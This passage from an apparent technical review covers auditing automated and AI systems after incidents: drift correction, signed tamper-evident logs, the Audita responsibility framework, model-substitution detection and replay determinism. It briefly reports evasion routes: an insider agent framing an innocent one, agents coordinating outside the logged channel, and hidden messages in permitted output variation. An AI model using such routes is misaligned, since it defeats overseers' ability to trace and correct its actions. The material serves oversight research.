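Training on all the available data does not fully correct for drift either. *Feature Space Novelty Detection for Open-Set Recognition of Root-Pathogen Volatiles* (2026) reports accuracies of 85% to 89% after training on nine batches and testing on the remaining one. Each batch served as the test set in turn, so most of the classifiers were trained partly on data collected after the test period, which a working plant would not have.

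A compromise is to leave the approved model unchanged and correct its output. *Open-Ended Scenario Reasoning for Specialist Model Adaptation* (2026) does this for models that estimate quantities a plant cannot measure continuously. It limits the size of the correction, and when the evidence is unclear, it shrinks the correction or returns to the original output. If the model estimates 50, the proposed correction is +8 and the limit is 5, the plant would use 55. Logging both the original and corrected estimates shows how much the correction contributed.

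Engineers can also update the model in steps. *Slack More, Predict Better* (2026) describes retraining on a schedule, such as weekly, or when a warning measure stays above a threshold for several consecutive periods. This seems the best default for a gas alarm, because engineers can test each version before deploying it, including on gases that haven't appeared for a year, and it stays fixed while in use. Continuous learning makes more sense where drift is too fast for stepwise updates and a wrong estimate does little harm.

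### Re-creating an old decision

Suppose a classifier reported ammonia during an ethanol leak, and an investigator wants to know why.

| What to keep | What it allows |
|---|---|
| Raw sensor recordings, with times, temperature and humidity | Recalculating the 128 numbers and checking for gradual changes |
| The processing code and scaling values | Giving the model exactly the input it had |
| The model's weights at that moment, with any ensemble weights or output correction | Repeating the answer |
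| A fixed copy of the training data, the training code and the seed | Finding out how the model learned the mistake |
| Reference-gas readings from before and after the leak | Estimating how far the sensors had drifted |

None of this takes much storage space. A 350-second measurement with sixteen sensors, each read 100 times a second, produces 560,000 values, or about 1.1 megabytes at two bytes each. A day of continuous measurement would produce less than 300 megabytes. One of Warner and colleagues' networks has 14,315 weights, so saving a model of that size after every measurement would add about 14 megabytes a day. Operators can therefore keep a complete record even of a model that never stops learning, provided that they set up the logging in advance.

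The copy of the training data needs its own version number and description, as the correction to batch 10 shows. The repository's page also gives the dates of the 36 months of measurements as January 2007 to February 2011, a span of 50 months. Zhang and Zhang give January 2008 as the start.

With these records, an investigator can easily reproduce the classifier's answer but can only estimate the sensor's condition at the time. If a reference gas read 50 on Monday and 44 on Friday, it would have read about 47 on Wednesday under steady drift, but 44 if contamination on Tuesday caused the whole drop. Testing the sensor now can't settle which happened, because ageing and new exposures have changed it since the leak.

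## Auditing after an incident: records, replay and responsibility

After an incident, people want different things from an audit. Suppose a cart in an automated warehouse hits a worker. The worker's lawyer wants proof of which commands the cart received. Engineers want to reproduce the failure so they can test a repair. The insurer wants to know whose component caused the collision.

| Aim | Records needed | Why other records fall short |
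|---|---|---|
| Prove what happened | Commands, readings and times, with evidence of who wrote each entry and whether any are missing | The owner of an ordinary debugging log can edit it |
| Make it happen again | Software, weights, exact inputs, seeds and arithmetic settings | A signed list of commands can't be run |
| Find which component caused it | A state from which to restart the system with one command changed, and the rules each component had to follow | An exact replay repeats the collision without showing what would have prevented it |

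Even a complete log doesn't make everything replayable. *Proof of Execution* (2026) distinguishes three categories: deterministic computations, which an auditor can rerun directly; outside data, which the auditor can replay if someone saved a copy; and uncaptured influences, which no replay covers. For the cart, these might be the planning program, the camera images and the grip of the floor that day. A successful replay shows that the record is internally consistent, but not that the outside world hasn't changed.

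### Signed messages and sealed records

*Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) describes an audit system for groups of robots, software agents and human supervisors. Every message contains its author's name, the command, references to the earlier messages it acts on, the effect the author expects and a digital signature. The author computes the signature from the message with a secret key. Anyone can check it with the matching public key, and changing a single character of the message makes the check fail. Recipients also sign receipts.

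The recorder seals the messages in batches at regular intervals. It computes a *hash*, a short fingerprint, of each message, then combines the hashes repeatedly until one remains. This last hash, the *Merkle root*, depends on every message in the batch. The recorder chains it to the previous batch and gives it to all parties. If the warehouse operator later deletes a command, the others can detect the deletion and see whose message is missing. The records are small, at 393 bytes per signed message and 118 kilobytes for a complete incident.

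A signature proves who sent a message but not whether its content is true, so a drifting gas sensor would sign its wrong readings too. The guarantees also hold only if nobody steals a key, and they don't cover messages deleted before sealing.

### Two commands and one collision

Suppose two planning agents, A and B, each order the cart to speed up from 1 to 2 metres per second, although a site rule limits it to 1 near people. The cart hits a worker. Reruns in a simulator show that either command alone would have caused the collision.

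| A's command | B's command | Collision |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | Kept | Yes |
| Removed | Kept | Yes |
| Kept | Removed | Yes |
| Removed | Removed | No |

An auditor who removes one command at a time would clear both agents. Audita looks instead for minimal sets of commands whose removal prevents the harm, and grades each set:

`responsibility = 1 / (commands changed + commands held fixed)`

An agent's grade is the highest grade of any set that contains one of its messages. Here the only such set contains both commands, and nothing else has to be held fixed, so A and B each get 1/2. If the collision had required both commands, removing either would have prevented it and each agent would get 1, so these grades are not shares of the blame.

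Now suppose someone deletes B's command from the sealed record. The auditor can see that a message is missing but not whether it helped to cause the collision. If it did, A and B each have a responsibility of 1/2; if it didn't, A has 1 and B has 0. Audita therefore reports an interval of 1/2 to 1 for A and 0 to 1/2 for B. B can make its responsibility uncertain by deleting the command, but can't get Audita to report it as exactly 0.

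Audita checks whether each command's effect reached the outcome before it assigns grades. If a safety lock had kept B's command from the motor, A would get a grade of 1 and B would get 0, although B would still have broken the speed rule. The verdict therefore lists four things separately: what each agent had to do, whether it did so, whether that made a difference, and how serious the harm was. Failing to act can also count as a cause. If a supervisor should have stopped the cart and didn't, Audita reruns the incident with the missing stop command inserted.

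### Rerunning an incident with a change

Audita reports a cause only if a rerun confirms it. The rerun is exact if the auditor can fix the weights, seeds, tools and simulator, and if the server handles one rerun at a time. Du and Chen warn that simultaneous requests can make a rerun inexact even in a batch-invariant mode.

With a hosted model that the auditor cannot fix, Audita uses repeated trials. It runs the incident n times with the suspected command and n times without it, and reports a cause only if:

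`observed fall in the accident rate ≥ δ + 2 × sqrt(ln(4/α) / (2n))`

Here δ is the smallest effect that matters and α is the permitted chance of a false report. With α = 0.05 and 100 runs each way, removing the command must lower the observed accident rate by δ plus 30 percentage points for an effect to be reported. With 1,000 runs each way, the added margin is still 9 points. Even if δ were zero, a command that raised the risk by 5 points would usually go unreported with 3,500 or fewer runs each way. This uncertainty comes from chance in the reruns, unlike the responsibility interval of 1/2 to 1, which came from a missing record.

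A rerun with a corrected action can also succeed for reasons unrelated to the correction, because an agent may do better on its second attempt. *ReplayRCA* (2026) calls for a paired placebo, a rerun from the same point with the original action. If 80 of 100 reruns avoid the collision with the correction and 60 of 100 avoid it without, the correction accounts for only 20 percentage points. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) accounts for chance by having the agent choose one step again, letting the run continue and measuring how the distribution of outcomes shifts.

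All of this depends on restoring the original situation accurately. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) studies which reconstructed situations are good enough to analyse. It does not treat matching observations as evidence that a repair would work.

### How well Audita finds the cause

Du and Chen tested Audita on simulated accidents in a factory with several robots. Each family of incidents has a known answer.

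| Family | What happens | Correct finding |
|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | Either of two commands is enough | 1/2 each |
| Inert twin | The messages are the same, but a lock stops the second command | Only the first caused harm |
| Pre-emption | A halt stops one dangerous command, and a later one causes the accident | Only the later one caused harm |
| Omission | A supervisor fails to send a required halt | The supervisor is at fault |
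| Delegation chain | Agents faithfully pass on an earlier agent's error | The agent that introduced it is at fault |
| Unexpected start-up | A machine moves during maintenance because nobody halted it | The missing halt is at fault |
| No cause | An outside event causes the accident | No agent is responsible |

Another test used a live team of language-model agents that solved school maths problems. The baselines were a language model that identifies a culprit from the log, a method that removes one message at a time, a statistical anomaly detector, and Shapley values, which average an agent's effect over different combinations of agents. The error is the distance between the reported and true responsibilities.

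| Method | Simulated accidents, average of five families | Live maths team |
|---|---|---|
| Audita | 0.000 | 0.159 |
| Language model reading the whole log | 0.303 | 0.589 |
| Removing one message at a time | 0.433 | 0.408 |
| Shapley values | 0.452 | 0.223 |
| Anomaly detector | 0.900 | – |

The zero shows only that Audita applies its definition of responsibility correctly, not that a court would agree with it, because Du and Chen calculated the true answers with separate code but the same definition. The language model could also name only one culprit, which guaranteed an error when two agents shared responsibility. Its results on accidents that were nobody's fault are stronger evidence against it, because it blamed someone in every run even though the prompt offered "NONE" as an answer. Audita blamed nobody in 300 such accidents.

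Audita's advantage depends on being able to rerun the incident. On 184 existing logs that nobody could rerun, a reduced version of it identified the right agent 40.8% of the time, compared with 41.3% to 51.1% for language models.

Forged entries caused an innocent agent to be blamed in all 450 attempts on an unsigned copy of the record, but had no effect on the signed one. An insider with a valid key can still implicate an innocent agent by waiting for that agent's message before sending a dangerous command, then citing the message as the reason. Removing the message would prevent the accident, so the innocent agent gets a responsibility of 1. This attack worked in all 600 test incidents, but Audita never found the innocent agent culpable, because that agent had broken no rule.

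The verdict therefore depends heavily on the list of rules. When Du and Chen changed only the rules, not the causal facts, the finding of culpability changed in 69.8% of cases. Audita also can't detect influence outside the recorded channel. When agents did 31% of their coordination outside that channel, Audita missed 15.7% of the responsibility.

Computing time is another limit. Analyzing an incident with 8 interacting commands took 0.92 seconds, and analyzing one with 14 took 62 seconds. Since each extra command roughly doubles the time, an incident with 24 would take about 18 hours.

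Du and Chen used no physical robots. They based the accident families on 42 public records of robot accidents, but none describes two commands that were each enough to cause the harm, and only one describes a delegation chain. Cases like the two-agent collision come from legal theory and may be rare in factories.

### Checking which model produced an output

An auditor who reruns a model has to know which one the provider used. A provider might save money by secretly using *quantization*, which stores the weights with fewer digits. Rerunning the advertised model and requiring an exact match would catch this, but it would also fail honest providers. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) points out that a correct computation on different hardware may not match bit for bit.

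Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, accept small differences and measure their size. When a common type of server samples a token, it adds a random number to each candidate's score and picks the highest total. If the auditor knows the seed, the auditor can reproduce those random numbers. The auditor feeds the provider's text through a trusted copy of the model, adds the same random numbers, and calculates for each token:

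`gap = auditor's highest total − total for the provider's token`

The gap is zero if the provider and auditor choose the same token, which happened for more than 98% of tokens in honest runs. Suppose the provider wrote "have", which has a total of 21.3 in the auditor's copy, while the auditor's choice, "know", has 21.4. Rounding could easily cause this gap of 0.1, but a gap of 3 would be suspicious. The auditor caps extreme values, averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the average with those from honest runs.

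Karvonen and colleagues scored detection with a measure that considers only false-alarm rates up to 1%, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The method scored above 0.999 at detecting 4-bit quantization within 300 tokens. Subtler changes, such as storing a model's attention data in 8 bits, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. If the provider also sent compressed copies of the model's internal values, two tokens were enough to detect 4-bit quantization.

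A 1% false-alarm rate can be too high when cheating is rare. Suppose an auditor tests 10,000 batches of text, of which ten come from cheating providers. A test that caught all ten would also flag about 100 honest batches. Retesting the flagged providers on fresh text would remove nearly all the false alarms if the errors were independent.

A tolerance wide enough for all legitimate hardware can also hide real changes. With Qwen3-30B, accepting several types of GPU made a sampling temperature of 1.1 hard to distinguish from the advertised 1.0. One legitimate implementation differed from the reference about as much as a version with 8-bit attention data did, so the auditor has to decide which differences to accept. The method also needs the model's weights, so outsiders cannot use it to check closed commercial models.

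Outsiders without the weights or the provider's help can examine only the text a model produces. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) reports that a simple classifier based on short strings of characters could detect quantization in a 70-billion-parameter model but not in an 8-billion-parameter one. The classifier picked the correct provider out of nine for 13% of texts, barely better than the 11% expected from guessing.

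Some faults are too small for any tolerance test to catch. In *Deterministic LLM Inference Across GPU Kernels*, Teng-Ruei Chen (2026) planted five types of error in the final scaling and rounding step of an 8-bit model's arithmetic. A set of checks missed four of the five every time. The errors changed a result by at most one step of the number format, which correct rounding can also do.

Chen's remedy is to allow only powers of two as scaling factors. Multiplying by a power of two changes only the exponent, so it normally causes no rounding, and correct programs must then agree exactly. Two different kernels produced identical text for all eight test prompts at three model sizes. The models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text, changed by less than half a per cent.

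### How similar are two runs?

Auditors also need to measure how closely runs agree when they can legitimately differ. *From Accuracy to Auditability* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviews such measures for banks, which must be able to explain decisions such as refusing a loan. Some of these measures suit machines better than others.

| Measure | What it compares | Result in finance | Use for physical systems |
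|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Whether outputs are identical | 82% to 85% of texts when a model ran on four GPUs instead of one | Good for replaying a computation, too strict for motion |
| Jaccard index | Overlap between two short lists | 0.71 to 0.76 for the top three reasons for a credit decision | Good for lists, such as the worst faults on a power grid |
| Flip rate | How often the decision changes | 22.8% to 30.0% of Bitcoin transactions in fraud detection | Good for choices such as braking or not |
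| Edit distance | Changes needed to turn one series of actions into another | No new measurement | Useful if the auditor also compares times |
| Cosine distance | Direction of two lists of numbers | Used for a fraud model's internal values | Poor, because it ignores size |
| Semantic similarity | Meaning of two texts | 0.88 to 0.99 in the comparison of one and four GPUs | Risky for commands |

The Jaccard index is the number of items two lists share divided by the number of distinct items across both. If two runs each give three reasons and share two of them, the index is 2/4, or 0.5. If lists that differ usually differ by one reason, an average of 0.76 means that nearly half of all pairs differ, since 0.52 × 1 + 0.48 × 0.5 = 0.76. Zhou and colleagues instead take it to mean that about one run in four gives different reasons. The flip rates compare models trained from different random seeds,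 so they are little evidence of whether one trained model gives the same output each time it runs on the same input.

The cosine distance between motor commands of (1, 2) and (10, 20) is zero, although the second command is ten times as strong. "Open valve 3" and "open valve 8" could receive a high semantic similarity score. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that filler words can hide differences in names and amounts.

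For machines, it seems better to measure the largest gap in position, in metres, and also check whether the outcome changed. Audita adds an *action-match* score, the share of actions in a rerun that agree with the original in type, target and settings within stated tolerances. A rerun that matches 19 of 20 commands scores 0.95, but the score is of little use if the unmatched command was to brake.

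### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically so that people can trace how the systems operated. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) lists this alongside duties to keep technical documentation, allow human oversight and monitor systems after sale. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect in July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, although Du and Chen describe the logging duty as already in force. Cars and aircraft mostly fall under their own sectors' rules instead.

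For cars, UN Regulation No. 157 on automated lane keeping requires a record of events such as the system switching on or off, prompting the driver to take over or starting an emergency manoeuvre. US rules don't require manufacturers to fit crash recorders, but they specify what a fitted recorder must save, including speed and braking. In December 2024, NHTSA issued a rule extending the period saved before a crash from 5 seconds to 20 and raising the recording rate from two readings a second to ten. NHTSA also requires companies to report certain crashes that involve automated driving. In the school bus incidents, a crash recorder probably wouldn't have saved any data, because the cars didn't hit anyone.

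None of these rules requires a company to be able to rerun its system and get the same result. The AI Act also doesn't specify how much two runs may differ. According to Zhou and colleagues, it leaves standards bodies to decide how much variation is acceptable.

Logs alone may not be enough for a victim who seeks compensation. Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues (2022), in *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI*, studied cleaning robots, delivery drones and robots in education. They found that even with the defendant's documentation, training data and logs, an expert could struggle to prove what caused the harm, because the systems are opaque, hard to predict and may keep learning. The EU has since revised its product liability law to clarify that software can count as a product, for which a producer can be liable without being at fault. Under product liability, the victim normally still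 has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. A rerun with one command changed could help prove causation.

Keeping enough data for a replay can also reduce privacy. A robotaxi log that lets an investigator replay a stop at a school bus, for example, contains video of the children. Jenkins and colleagues warn that records kept for accountability can become a form of surveillance. They suggest giving different people access to different parts of a record, and keeping evidence of incidents longer than routine data.

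### Is bitwise replay worth the cost?

*EigenAI* (2026) argues that bitwise replay is essential when the parties don't trust each other. If honest reruns can differ even slightly, a mismatch no longer shows whether a provider cheated. Cankaya's *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) adds that a dishonest operator could use the permitted variation to hide messages in a model's output.

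Cankaya also argues that exact replay doesn't have to be slow. Unmodified servers gave identical results when they used the same type of GPU, software, number format, batch size and way of splitting the model across GPUs. Of these, only the batch size changes during use, so the operator would need to record one extra whole number each time the model runs. Recording it avoids the slowdown of batch-invariant kernels.

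The main exception was a kernel, used for some compressed models, that performed atomic adds in an order nobody had recorded. An auditor may not need the original GPU, because Cankaya built a program that reproduces the arithmetic of several Nvidia GPUs on an ordinary processor. However, most of its tests covered separate parts of a small model.

Karvonen and colleagues expect statistical checks to remain necessary because real providers use different GPUs and custom software. Engineers can also use repeated trials to estimate how often a failure occurs and whether a repair makes it rarer. They can't learn this from an exact replay, which produces the same failure every time.

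Hao-Hsuan Chen (2026), in *Insuring Every Action*, proposes a compromise for agents that change databases or issue refunds. The language model's output may vary, but a deterministic program checks each proposed action, estimates its risk and either permits it or substitutes a safer one. An auditor who has the proposal, the state of the system and the rules can replay the program's decision bit for bit. The replay would show why the program allowed a bad command, but not why the model proposed it. The method is harder to apply to physical machines, because the program can replace a refund with a request for human approval, but a moving cart can't wait for approval.

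The right choice seems to depend on whom the auditor distrusts. Exact replay and signatures are worth considerable effort if a vendor may have swapped the model or altered the log. Engineers who trust their own records and want to prevent the next accident will usually learn more from complete logs and repeated trials. When a small network runs on the machine's own computer, exact replay takes so little work that there is hardly a reason to omit it.

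Neither approach fully reconstructs a physical accident. An investigator could prove that A and B ordered the warehouse cart to speed up, and could rerun both planners exactly, but could only estimate whether the cart would have stopped in time at 1 metre per second. That also depends on its load, its brakes, the floor and how the worker moved.
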